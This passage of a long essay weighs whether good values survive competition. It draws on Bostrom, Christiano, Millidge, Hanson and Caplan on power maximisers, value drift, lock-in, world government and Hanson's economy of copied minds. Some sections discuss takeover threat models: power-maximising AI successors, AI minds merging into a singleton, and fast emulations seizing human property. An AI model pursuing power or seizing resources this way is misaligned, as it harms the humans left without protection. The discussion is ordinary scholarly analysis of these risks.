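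But a power maximiser could also arise gradually. A company might start out wanting profits to cure a disease, then find that the divisions most devoted to growth win the internal budget battles. After enough rounds, the company would pursue growth for its own sake. If each small step towards valuing power for itself brings a small advantage, selection can produce a power maximiser without anyone having designed one. How far this goes depends on whether there is always a further advantage to gain. Competition is sometimes circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and then no single set of values need win.

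### Values that cannot wait

Expanding first works for values that people can postpone acting on, such as the wish to create as many happy lives as possible. They have to respect their other values during the competition itself.

Moral constraints are the clearest case. Someone who refuses to lie, steal or kill can't copy a strategy that depends on doing so, and being honest a billion years later doesn't make up for it. Even people without strict rules may object to the most competitive strategy, since it might involve exploitation, tyranny or a lot of suffering, which an indifferent rival would ignore. The probes themselves might suffer. A possible reply is that probes would be mostly fuel, engines and machinery, with little computation, so any suffering would be tiny compared with the happiness that came later. That might satisfy a utilitarian, but not someone who thinks it wrong to use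 the probes this way at all.

A side with good values may also have people to protect. Humans need air, food and a habitable planet, and a rival that needs none of these can threaten humans to extract concessions. Defending them leaves fewer resources for expansion, but the side may lose what it was fighting for if it doesn't.

Reflection takes time, so if two powers can launch probes this year and one stops to consider whether its plans are wise, the other gets the nearest stars. The reckless power still arrives first even if its plans are a mistake by its own standards, one it would have corrected had it thought about them. This puts Christiano's two proposals in tension, since his altruists are supposed to deliberate at leisure and also keep up with rivals who don't.

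Persuasion is another weak point, because it may be easier to win people over to some values than to others for reasons unrelated to the values' merits, and powerful AI could widen the gap. Alice can't leave this to her AI, because she needs to talk to other people to think well, and those conversations expose her to manipulation. Christiano doesn't expect to completely separate deliberation from competition here.

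Liberal societies have competed well despite their scruples, but only for roughly a century, against a small sample of possible political systems, and under conditions that advanced AI may change. A better argument that good values can compete is that bad agents can have handicaps too. A cruel empire may have taboos, fragile citizens and unpersuasive ideas, so the worse of two rivals doesn't always have the advantage. With many competitors over a long time, however, selection should favour those with the fewest handicaps.

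### The cost of faithful successors

Not caring whether its values drift may be the most important advantage a rival can have, because every plan to postpone good lives depends on successors who still want them. Values may be easy to preserve when a probe builds copies of itself, but it is harder when each generation designs a more capable one. A designer who insists on checking that the new mind shares her values has to spend time and resources doing so, while a rival who is happy with any powerful descendant can go ahead at once.

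Suppose, for illustration, that a lineage that never checks whether its descendants keep its values grows by 5% a year, while 2% of it drifts away to other values. The part that keeps the original values grows by about 3%. Moderate checking that reduced growth by half a percentage point and cut drift to 0.1% would raise this to 4.4%, while perfect checking that reduced growth by three points would lower it to 2%. Among lineages that try to keep their values, selection might therefore favour those that tolerate a little drift, which would keep producing new values for selection to act on. A founder that didn't care what its descendants wanted would get the full 5%.

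On this view, values and competition remain linked, and no group can compete to the end and then return to its original aims. Competitive pressure should be greatest at frontiers, where groups gain by claiming resources quickly and new kinds of minds are hardest to check.

The main reply is that checking a mind would take only a tiny share of the resources of a mind able to take stars apart. Even using ten times as much as necessary would make little difference to it. It would also need to work out the theory only once, after which checking each upgrade would be easy. But checking may get harder as minds become more capable. A superintelligence could probably verify a human-sized mind in minutes, while verifying another superintelligence built on unfamiliar principles might stay hard however clever the verifier became. Nobody yet knows whether the ability to check minds grows faster than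 the difficulty of checking them.

If coupling continues, competition would at least tend to wear down rigid bad values as well as good ones, because an AI fanatically attached to paperclips would face the same disadvantages from keeping its goal fixed.

### Is concern for suffering a handicap?

According to the grabby values selection thesis, some values encourage expansion more than others, and the agents who end up with the most territory will tend to have those values. This is nearly a truism, but how strong the effect is remains an open question. This selection could operate within a civilisation, as expansionist members outgrow the rest, or between civilisations that settle different regions. A civilisation that fixes its values early largely stops the selection within itself, but not the selection between civilisations.

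Anyone who wants to create good things can expand first and create them later, which weakens the effect. Expanding first helps much less with preventing bad things. For example, settlers who value happiness and don't mind suffering can expand at once. Settlers who value happiness but also want to avoid suffering have to consider in advance how to avoid wars with civilisations they may meet, whether the simulations they run along the way might contain minds in pain, and what would happen if someone corrupted their probes' instructions, because after the expansion the harm would already have happened. They may even doubt that they should expand at all.

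The cautious settlers could join the others and argue for more care from inside. But if caution slows the project, its leaders have a reason to sideline the cautious settlers, and those who remain will be the ones who don't argue for more care. The future could then contain plenty of happiness but very little effort to prevent suffering.

This effect could be small for two reasons. If propulsion is cheap enough for even half-hearted settlers to travel at close to the speed of light, caution before launch delays them but doesn't slow their travel. Long expansion may also require a society that keeps finding and correcting its own errors, and such a society might make moral progress along with scientific progress. The second argument is speculative, since a society could excel at physics without ever asking whether its simulations suffer. The case that selection works against this one concern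 seems stronger than the case that it works against good values in general, because it requires only that some settlers be more cautious than others, not that anyone want expansion for its own sake.

### What has to be true

Good values can compete only if either wasting resources gives very little extra speed or no powerful agent wants to waste them. The first condition depends on physics, and the second depends on which agents people create and whether ordinary competitors gradually turn into power maximisers.

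People with good values also need to start with a large share of power. The copying theorem applies to a majority, and even a majority must understand what its rivals are doing and be able to do the equivalent. They then need successors whose values they can easily check, and the discipline to stop expanding at the right time, after a very long period in which stopping would have been premature.

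To compete, people with good values must also be able to put off acting on them. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, at any time and by any means, has the least to fear from competition. Most people have more to fear, because they care about how people win, who suffers on the way and what happens to the humans alive today.

This view also relies on lock-in more than it first appears to, because an instruction that survives billions of years of copying is a fixed value that someone has to choose before launch. Telling the probes to await further orders would leave the choice of values open for longer, but someone would still have to decide whose orders they obey.

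## The case for competition: what it creates and what central control risks

Bostrom and Christiano disagree about whether good values can survive competition, but both assume people already have those values when the competition starts. Other writers think that competition produced those values, or that it is at least safer than any power strong enough to stop it. A defender of competition can claim that it yields good values, that it yields tolerable ones, or only that central control would yield worse ones, which even someone who expects little good from competition can believe.

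### How harsh competition could produce kindness

In a keynote talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge responded to Alexander's fear that competing AI systems would multiply to the edge of subsistence and lose every value except growth. He objected that living things have competed at the edge of subsistence for most of their history, and that this competition produced humans, who love their friends. He argued that a theory in which such competition destroys everything of value must therefore be wrong somewhere.

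He explains human drives by their usefulness. Affection is useful because an animal with friends gets help when it is in trouble. Play and curiosity are ways of exploring. Anger deters cheating, and even envy helps by turning the group against anyone who is becoming too strong to restrain. Pets and other mammals show versions of these drives, so he doubts that they are unique to humans. Cultures later turned them into ideas that people could teach, such as duty, honour and justice. He thinks liberalism spread because people who tolerate each other's beliefs can work together in large numbers, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

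Alexander listed spare resources among the things that protect art and kindness, but Millidge thinks when competitive pressure eases, behaviour drifts at random, mostly towards things that neither work well nor matter to anyone.

Bostrom would accept much of this history, but he doubts that competition would favor the same habits again in an economy of software minds. One commenter on the talk shares this doubt, arguing that evolution could have solved the same problems in other ways and that another social, tool-using species might have instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

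### Why one type need not take over

Millidge offers plankton as a counterexample to Alexander's rats, which all end up alike. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet there are a great many kinds rather than one that has replaced the rest. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be best at everything, and each new species creates openings for others.

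Selection can also depend on how common a type is, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection. When one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. He compares this to politics, where people band together against whoever is about to take over.

The earlier calculation of how small advantages compound assumed that power maximisers keep the same advantage for ever. Suppose it falls as they spread:

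s = a − b × x

Here x is the maximisers' share of all resources, a is their yearly advantage when they are rare, and b measures how much opposition reduces that advantage as they become common. Their share stops growing when their advantage, s, reaches zero, at x = a / b. If a is 1%, they level off at half of all resources when b is 2%, and at a quarter when b is 4%. In both cases eudaemonic agents survive without a singleton. But if b is only 0.5%, the advantage never reaches zero and the maximisers still take over, though more slowly than they would without opposition.

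Nobody knows what b would be, but it is probably lowest where there are few neighbours to form an opposition, as at the edge of settled space. Variety also doesn't guarantee value. Plankton are diverse, but Millidge doesn't suppose that they have values, and a world could contain a thousand strategies for growth, none of which leaves room for music.

### When cooperation wins

His argument for good values in particular is that cooperation wins contests. A group can beat individuals who fight alone, provided that it stops its own members from cheating. Suppose two traders each earn 3 from a deal if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 5 and leaves the partner with nothing. In a single deal, cheating pays whatever the other does. Now suppose that each deal leads to another with probability w, and that a trader who has been a victim once never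 trusts that partner again. Honesty is the better policy if

3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w), which is the same as w ≥ 1/2.

So even traders who care only about money should be honest if there is at least an even chance of another deal.

Millidge lists six conditions under which this kind of competition could produce values like ours, and has doubts about whether AI systems would meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What might change with AI |
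| --- | --- | --- |
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One system may far outgrow the others |
| Gains from trade | Partners are worth having | Systems with one goal each, such as paperclips or staplers, may have little to trade |
| Policing of defection | Many human values exist to deter cheats | Systems that read each other's minds may make cheating impossible, and the values unnecessary |
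| Memory and reputation | Past cheating has a price | Better memories could make cooperation stronger |
| Communication | Large groups can reach agreements | Systems could exchange thoughts directly, which would also help |
| Limited computation | Simple rules are cheaper than working out every case | Very capable systems may calculate each time whether to cheat |

The last condition is less obvious than the others. He thinks a rule such as "thou shalt not steal" condenses a long calculation whose result is that thieves usually make enemies and end up worse off. A mind that could do the whole calculation every time wouldn't need the rule, and would steal whenever it was sure of getting away with it. Perhaps such minds would never be sure, so their society would look civilised, but they would not have values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

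AI systems might also merge, which would undermine a theory that assumes separate players. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land risked the general deciding to become pharaoh, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself. Millidge thinks that minds might therefore join into much larger ones, as single cells once joined into animals, and that this could end in a singleton. He hopes that such a singleton would have better values than one imposed by a single group, because each member would have needed a reason to join. But a commenter points out that minds could merge without sharing an appealing ideal. A mind that wants paperclips could absorb one that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power by giving staples 1% of the weight in the merged mind's goals, and anyone with no bargaining power would get no weight.

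### Whom cooperation leaves out

In the trading example, honesty is more profitable than cheating because the victim can retaliate. Suppose one trader is too weak to refuse the next deal. The stronger trader then earns 5 every time by cheating and 3 by being honest, so cheating is more profitable whatever the value of w. The incentives that lead equals to cooperate therefore give them no reason to include anyone weaker.

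Several people raised this after Millidge's talk. One asked what humans, who cooperate so well with each other, have done to other species. Another compared a society of machines to a world of corporations, which can keep agreements and earn reputations but which nobody values for their own sake. Someone who appears to be Millidge agreed with much of this, replying that competition can produce goodness and did so among humans, but that future cooperation need not involve humans or lead to values we would call good.

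A further objection is that friendliness based only on usefulness differs from friendship because it ends when it stops being useful. Someone who is friendly only for personal gain will drop a friend who loses her job. Evolution gave humans affection that often outlasts its usefulness, but a mind that can work out when friendliness is useful may never need to develop affection.

Millidge suggests giving as many AI systems as possible values that overlap with ours, so that they band together against any that lack those values, and connecting human brains to AI so that people aren't left out. Both proposals try to bring humans into the cooperating group, which he evidently doesn't expect competition to do on its own. His case is good evidence that competition can create decent values among equals, but a much weaker reason to expect those values to protect people who have become far less capable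 than their neighbours.

### Would the result be tolerable?

A world of power maximisers could contain intelligent beings rather than just mindless replicators. To outcompete clever rivals, its inhabitants would need to build spacecraft, solve unfamiliar problems and keep learning. The world might also be varied, with new strategies constantly displacing old ones. Its worth would depend on how closely the things people value are connected to the abilities needed to win.

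Consciousness may be closely connected to the abilities that competition rewards. If any mind that models itself and its surroundings well enough is conscious, then Bostrom's rich world with no conscious beings in it could not arise, though no one understands consciousness well enough to say. Joy is harder to count on. Successful agents might take pleasure in getting what they want, but dread could motivate them just as well. Some people see beauty in anything that does its job efficiently, though this is more plausible for a racing yacht than for a warehouse. Cooperation has an obvious competitive use, at least among equals. Care for the weak has the least competitive use, since a competitor usually gains nothing by looking after someone who can never repay it.

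Even a close connection between joy and success might not last. Exam results are a fair guide to what pupils understand until schools teach only what is in the exam. Similarly, joy might accompany success in ordinary conditions but disappear under strong enough selection for success alone.

The natural world is perhaps the nearest comparison to a future shaped by competition. It is full of variety and ingenuity, but also of hunger and parasites, and people disagree about whether it is good on balance. The answer affects the bet in premise 5, because the better an evolutionary future would be, the more likely an attempt to fix good values must be to succeed for it to be worth making. But the uncertainty also counts against leaving competition entirely alone, because nobody can rule out a terrible result.

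### Central power as a source of lock-in

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* that humanity should spend centuries reflecting on its values before it does anything irreversible, and suggested international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), replied that a power strong enough to enforce this might fix values itself. He accepted that competition could eventually make values converge, but guessed that they would converge much faster under central organisations, or global mobs, with the power to regulate competition.

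Part of his reason is that he thinks many people want such regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose under competition. A body with authority over all competition would enable these people to lock in their own values everywhere. He thinks MacAskill is less certain about present values than they are. But he doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past, so he expects less from a long period of reflection than MacAskill does.

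Central power may also decay. Assadi cites Hanson's observation that firms, legal systems and software seem to rot with age, much as organisms do, and that a world government might perform increasingly badly because it had no competitors. The subjects of a singleton could not switch to a rival or to a new entrant, as the customers of a declining shop can.

A government that falls apart can't hold values fixed, so the risk of decay is in tension with the fear of lock-in. But a singleton could lose its ability to do anything useful long before it lost its ability to suppress rivals. Decay is also a problem for Bostrom's taxes and subsidies, which officials would have to run well for as long as civilisation lasted. If they became incompetent, selection would resume.

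### Tyranny without neighbours

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks totalitarian states have trouble lasting partly because they have freer neighbours. In a post on Econlib (2005), he argues that a regime survives only if its leaders hand over power to successors who still believe in it. But to keep up with its rivals, it has to expose those successors to the outside world, where they may lose their faith. For example, China's new leaders began opening the country to foreign trade within a few years of Mao's death in 1976.

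A world government wouldn't have this problem, because there would be no other states to learn from or fall behind. Assadi quotes a chapter in which Caplan argues that stagnation might help such a regime, because officials can more easily ban all change than judge which changes are dangerous. Technology could also solve the succession problem. Leaders who don't age and AI systems whose goals never change could, as Assadi suggests, help humanity choose its future, but a tyrant could use both to stay in power.

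In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the danger as real but less pressing than some others, because a regime would have to clear several unlikely steps. It would need to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. These steps lower the risk in the world as it is, but Caplan's warning is about people who would create a world government to prevent other catastrophes, because a future tyrant could then take it over without having to conquer the world.

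Suppose, for illustration, that a world government would cut the chance of value erosion from 40% to 20% but raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 5% to 15%. If a good future is worth 100 and an eroded one 10, the lower risk of erosion adds 0.2 × 90 = 18 to the expected value of the future. If a future under tyranny is worth 0, the higher risk of tyranny subtracts 0.1 × 100 = 10, leaving a net gain of 8. If it is worth −100, the higher risk subtracts 0.1 × 200 = 20, and the world government produces a net loss of 2.

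Control can do harm without becoming totalitarian. An authority that wants to stop power maximisers from dominating has to act while they are still weak, so it must judge people by what their descendants might become. Suppose a religious community with large families asks to settle a distant moon. A cautious official refuses because the community might outnumber everyone else in a few centuries. The official also turns down a company that designs faster-learning minds and a colony that wants no limit on copying. Each refusal is defensible, but together they may leave no room for anything new. Guilds, too, could defend their rules as protecting standards while using them to keep out better competitors.

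A narrow ban on creating agents that want growth for its own sake would do less damage than this. But people who argue for control tend to imagine the version they would design themselves, and the version that is adopted may be different.

### Selection that is too weak

In recent years Hanson has worried about what he calls cultural drift, which is almost the reverse of value erosion. It is a kind of value drift in which the customs of whole societies wander because selection is too weak to correct them. All but two of the posts in his list, *My Culture Posts*, date from October 2023 or later, so most of this work came after his reply to MacAskill.

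Robin Hanson compares cultural evolution to driving in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. A car stays on the road if the bends are gentle and the driver can see them and steer in time. Cultures stay adaptive if there are many of them, if harmful customs bring quick penalties, and if neither the world nor the customs change too fast. He thinks all of these conditions have worsened since 1700.

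| | Around 1700 | Today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities | One or two hundred nations, whose elites largely share one culture |
| Penalty for a harmful custom | Famine, defeat or absorption by neighbours | Weak, and mostly through lower fertility |
| Time for the world economy to double | About 1,000 years | Less than 20 years |
| Attitude to changing customs | Mostly hostile | Often eager, especially in youth movements |

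Food, clothes and films still vary a lot, but Hanson thinks this variety hardly affects which groups grow. He cares more about rules that nearly the whole world shares. If almost every country forbids payment for organs, for instance, selection has very little variation to act on. He also argues that a large market can improve products quickly while its basic culture gets worse, because a shared culture improves mainly through competition with other cultures.

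Falling fertility is the symptom that alarms Hanson most. He expects population to shrink, innovation to stall and insular, fertile groups to take over, as Christians did in the Roman Empire. The Amish, a Christian group that restricts its use of modern technology, number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would number about 410 million in 200 years and 13 billion in 300. He admires their honesty and their care for neighbours, but doubts that they would preserve democracy, gender equality or open inquiry. They might later grow rich, merge into a single culture and decline in turn. In an October 2026 post, *Directed Culture Trials*, he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt that don't depend on mass death or fragmentation.

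Hanson's diagnosis partly supports the argument for lock-in. If he is right, people who leave the future alone will probably lose much of what they value, partly because of differences in fertility, and that part of the loss is value erosion in the ordinary sense. But his diagnosis also counts against the usual remedy, because a singleton that imposed one culture would remove the remaining variety and have no rivals to expose its mistakes. Locking in today's values would mean locking in the results of several generations of poorly tested change. He told Ivan that he doesn't think a society can simply stop changing, and that people should instead pick the few things they care about most and attach them to a way of life that can spread.

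Hanson's proposed remedy has moved closer to control. In *The End of Culture* (July 2026), he favours deliberate steering, which would require people to learn how to manage cultures, build more competent governments and value adaptation more. One candidate is futarchy, his proposal for a government that uses betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed goals. Another is to let profit-seeking firms govern.

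A government that can change what its citizens value sounds a lot like the central power he warned about in 2022. He would direct that power towards whatever helps a group last, and he suggests that markets could judge the leaders of many small groups separately, which would preserve some rivalry. A single world futarchy would lack that rivalry as a safeguard. When Ivan told him that handing the problem to futarchy felt scary, he agreed that it should and said that the alternatives should feel just as scary.

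AI could restore selection without any of this. In another post, Hanson says he is a bit more optimistic about solving drift if broadly human-level AI or emulations arrive before our civilisation falls. AI systems could multiply until their wages fell to subsistence, and those with unproductive habits would then disappear quickly. He warns, however, that they might have no more cultural variety than we do. Bostrom fears much the same process, so Hanson's most hopeful route out of cultural drift depends on the conditions that the argument for lock-in is meant to prevent.

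## Economies of copied minds: does free copying leave anything worth having?

Hanson began working out the economics of copied minds decades before he wrote about cultural drift. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains into computers before they could build human-level AI from scratch. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the resulting society in much more detail ("em" is his word for an emulation). In both works, wages fall until they pay for little more than the computer a worker runs on.

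### How copying drives wages down

Factories can make machines quickly, but raising and training an adult takes about twenty years, and the resulting shortage of people keeps wages up. A new copy of an emulated mind is ready as soon as someone supplies a computer to run it, and it starts with all the original's skills.

Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy, and she agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. The copy might even start out with a loan for its computer, which it would repay from its fees. If a few lawyers reason like this, they keep making copies until pay falls close to the lowest level any of them will accept.

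Suppose clients spend $10 billion a year on contract lawyers whatever the fee, so halving the fee doubles the work they order. Suppose also that running an emulated lawyer costs $2,000 a year for hardware, energy and space.

| Lawyers at work | Yearly pay | Pay minus running cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $98,000 |
| 1 million | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 4 million | $2,500 | $500 |
| 5 million | $2,000 | $0 |

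An investor who pays for one of the first copies can share in a surplus of nearly $98,000 a year. The surplus falls to zero by the five-millionth lawyer, so copying stops. Human lawyers, who need food and housing, drop out long before then.

Training adds little to wages. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says the wage for a job must fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the job. If five million copies of a lawyer share a $1 million legal education, it adds only 20 cents to the cost of each. In his book, he estimates that once a thousand people had become emulations that compete for work, nearly all wages would fall to at most about four times the hardware cost. In the example, that would be $8,000 or less.

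Most people would refuse to make copies of themselves that had to live on so little. If every lawyer insisted that a copy earn at least $10,000, copying would stop at one million lawyers. But if one capable lawyer would accept $2,500, she could keep copying herself until there were four million lawyers, most of them her copies. Reluctance therefore protects wages only if nearly everyone shares it. Lenders would speed up the selection of people willing to copy themselves for less, because those with what Hanson calls "the most extreme and pliable values" are the most likely to repay.

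Hanson expects that, over many rounds of copying, selection will favour the lineages of emulations that earn the best long-term return. Someone who made copies just because she liked company would lose money and eventually own less. The favoured lineages give up what he calls "frills" but keep any comfort or leisure that pays for itself, so he doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible.

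### Where the surplus goes

Clients in the example still spend $10 billion a year, and they now get fifty times as many lawyers for it. The five million emulations spend all of that money on keeping themselves running, whereas human lawyers would have spent most of it on their homes, families and holidays.

Hanson expects wages to make up a growing share of world income, but individual workers wouldn't get rich, since they would spend nearly all their income on hardware, power and land. Competition would limit hardware makers' profits too. The lasting gains would go to people who own things that can't easily be reproduced, such as well-located land, and to those who invested before the economy began growing rapidly.

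At first those owners would be human. Hanson's book assumes an economy that doubles every month. If investments kept pace, $1,000 in shares would become about $4 million within a year. Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib (2016), called this growth rate its "single craziest claim", because zoning laws and shortages of key resources would get in the way. Even without such rapid growth, wages could fall if copies multiplied faster than demand for their work. But human savings would then grow more slowly while human wages collapsed.

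People with no assets would depend on charity or the state. Hanson would rather tax emulations and compensate the losers than ban copying, though he admits that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately.

Caplan objects to Hanson's description of humans as "marginalized" in this world. He thinks they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". In a follow-up on Econlib (2016), he asks whether anyone feels bad for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble cars. If he is right, owners' values may matter more than workers' values. An owner who loved music could pay for orchestras, or give her emulated staff their evenings off, even if wages elsewhere were at subsistence level.

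This depends on the owners keeping their property. Hanson hopes emulations would leave human wealth alone because everyone would rely on the same laws, which is also why workers today don't rob pensioners. Caplan replies that fast emulations would live through thousands of years during one human year. He calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a human year would be about 40%. That figure corresponds to about 100 generations. Hanson answers that he offered a reasonable hope rather than a guarantee, and that he can say little about what happens after the first year or two.

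Owners also compete with one another, and those who reinvest their income will outgrow those who spend it on things they value, such as orchestras. Hanson expects humans' share of wealth to fall even as their total wealth rises.

### The minds that would do the work

Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of about a thousand people. Employers could choose the best worker for each job from the whole human race, so a typical emulation would be as able and driven as an Olympic medallist or a head of state. He also expects emulations to be more religious, more conscientious and more likely to be married than people today, because he thinks such people are more productive. Children would be rare, since a copied adult is ready to work at once.

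In the introduction to The Age of Em, most emulated minds do office work in virtual reality, for perhaps twelve hours a day according to the book's summary. They have beautiful surroundings and never go hungry or fall ill, because scenery costs little compared with running a mind. Most are subjectively 50 or older, and they love their jobs.

At any given time, though, most emulations would be "spurs", copies that work on a task for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour of work as one that also rests for sixteen. Hanson thinks the emulations that thrive would see a spur's end as forgetting an afternoon rather than dying, and that people who found it horrifying would leave few copies.

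In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), Hanson describes a plumber who splits into a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, then all but one of them end. The survivor takes the rest of the day off and remembers a life of two-hour working days. But if he has 14 waking hours of leisure a day, the copies spend 2,000 hours working for every 14 hours of leisure, so more than 99% of their waking time is work. Whether this counts as a leisurely life depends on whether the value of leisure lies in what someone remembers or in all the hours anyone lives through.

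### Would these lives be worth living?

Hanson thinks poor emulations would still have lives worth living. He argues that they would not suffer the hunger, dirt and illness that usually come with poverty, and would suffer little from low status, since nearly everyone around them would be equally poor. He adds that productive people tend to be happier, and that most emulations would remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for. He also judges the future partly by how many creatures find their lives worth living, which favours a large population.

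By that standard, the crowded world can be better even if each life in it is worse. Suppose a lawyer on $2,000 has a life worth 1 unit of welfare, so five million of them have 5 million units in total. One million lawyers on $10,000 would have a smaller total if their lives were worth 4 units each, and a larger one if their lives were worth 6. Someone who cares about average welfare would prefer the smaller population in both cases.

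An emulation's consent is some evidence that its life is good, but selection weakens this evidence. The people who make the most copies are the ones most willing to accept a hard life. They may enjoy it, or they may put up with misery out of ambition or religious conviction, and copying would favour them in either case.

Caplan objects that employers could motivate emulations by threatening them with hunger, pain or death. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* by citing research on motivating workers, which he reads as showing that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical labour. Caplan answers that this research covers people who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists weren't, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. He also thinks harsh quotas often failed in the past because slave owners couldn't tell what each person was capable of, whereas the owner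 of a thousand copies would know almost exactly.

Hanson's research doesn't cover workers who can't leave, but a single weapons programme is thin evidence that terror improves skilled work in general. Hanson also argues that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence. In the example, enslaving a lawyer who would work for $2,500 saves at most $500 a year. That removes the incentive to enslave her for her wages, but an owner who believed fear would make her work much harder would still have a reason to enslave her.

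Much therefore depends on whether the law lets emulations quit. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan predicts that people would treat emulations much as they treat characters in video games. Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status*, his summary of the dispute, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless people were killed against their will, the first to be scanned would be volunteers who expected decent treatment.

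Caplan himself expects less terror than this exchange suggests, because he thinks people would copy the most "robot-like" humans, who would serve without complaint and wouldn't need threats. He thinks this world is astronomically unlikely but hopes it arrives, because biological humans would do very well in it. He doubts that emulations deserve the attention Hanson gives them unless they are conscious. So he and Hanson disagree about whose lives count as well as about how employers would behave.

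In his *Book Review* (2016), Alexander accepts most of Hanson's economics but not Hanson's view of the result. He admits that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are happy working eighteen hours a day. But *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty of food, and readers still recognise it as a dystopia. He would defend his own values even if they were provincial and arbitrary.

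### What selection might remove next

Alexander's greater fear is that the people in Hanson's world would not stay recognisably human. Hanson suggests that some emulations might accept adjustments that reduce sexual desire. Alexander expects employers to go much further. They could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to selected parts of a worker's brain, so that her attention never wandered, or control the circuits that make her feel rewarded. He thinks this could be worse than ordinary slavery, because she would never want to think about anything but her task.

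He compares the end point to the "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from his reading of the writer Nick Land. In his example, a battery company employs an inventor who wants to improve the world and a chief executive who wants a yacht, and its batteries power the cars in which parents drive their children to football. Algorithms gradually replace the inventor, the executive and the investors. Eventually the batteries power only lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Output keeps growing, but it no longer does anyone any good. Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers reach a similar end point by buying mental modules.

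Hanson argues in his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, that many of the traits Alexander wants to save are useful at work. Breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love and sex help people form relationships. He points out that Alexander writes long essays while holding a demanding job as a psychiatrist, and doubts that drugs to suppress Alexander's other interests would make him more productive overall.

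This is a good reason to expect early emulations to keep much of their humanity. It doesn't show that they would keep it for long, and Hanson says he isn't offering long-term assurances. A commenter on his reply notes that an emulation that did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over an industry. In the lawyer example, that would save $200 a year on each worker when the margin over running costs was close to zero. Any part of a mind that used a tenth of the hardware would have to earn at least that much.

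At first, people wouldn't know enough to make such cuts. An emulation is a copy of a brain its makers don't understand, and its parts depend on one another in complicated ways. Hanson therefore expects people to weaken the desire for art, sex or parenthood long before they can remove a whole capacity. He thinks the most deeply embedded features, such as those that support social life, would last longest. A commenter on Caplan's review doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without learning enough to switch off self-awareness. Hanson replies that nobody knows of a separate part that could be cut out while the rest kept working. He accepts that his forecasts may fail once people can redesign minds substantially.

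Assadi suggests that digital minds might lose some traits, as whales lost their feet. He notes that a mind could become a better worker by taking more joy in its work or by becoming more afraid of doing badly. If both improved output equally, competition would not favor the joyful mind over the fearful one.

A legal minimum wage could leave copies some income beyond what they need to exist. In the example, a minimum of $10,000 a year would support one million lawyers, each with $8,000 to spend on other things. But a neighbouring country without the law could sell the same work for a fifth of the price, and employers at home could hide extra copies on private computers. Hanson thinks a global limit on copying could work, but only with strong surveillance.

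### How much depends on emulations

The fall in wages happens only if copying is cheap, enough capable emulations are willing to copy themselves, they fail to organise against competing with one another, and nobody enforces a limit on their numbers. The third condition appears in a passage of the book that Caplan quotes on Econlib. A cartel of lawyers could keep pay high, but only if it controlled nearly every mind that could learn law.

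Hanson also assumes that emulations arrive while AI built from scratch is less than halfway to human ability. He based this on veteran AI researchers telling him that their own fields had covered only 5–10% of the distance in twenty years. That order now looks unlikely, because AI built from scratch already does a great deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain.

The wage mechanism doesn't need emulations. In the 2012 talk, Hanson argues that any machine that can do most human jobs and is easy to copy would bring falling wages, rapid growth and humans living off their investments. In his model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages rise at first because computers do only a few jobs and make human workers more productive. Wages can fall later, once machines replace more labour than they assist. Rising pay in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence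 against his forecast.

His case that the workers' lives would be good is much harder to apply to AI systems that aren't emulations. Emulations would love, gossip and take pride in their work because they began as people. Other AI systems might do none of this, and might feel nothing at all. If they feel nothing, paying only for their electricity would harm none of them, but having more of them would add nothing of value either. If they do have feelings, their makers may have trained them to want the work, and their willingness would then be even weaker evidence of their welfare than an emulation's consent is.

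If the workers feel nothing, anything worth having must come from how owners use the output. But property rights would protect only what those owners already hold, and nearly all the matter and energy in the universe is still unclaimed.

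## The race for space: how much would be burned?

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson works out how settlers would behave if they raced for these unclaimed resources. He pictures space as a desert dotted with "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which builds mines and factories and then launches its own seeds toward oases further out. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many seeds on the way.

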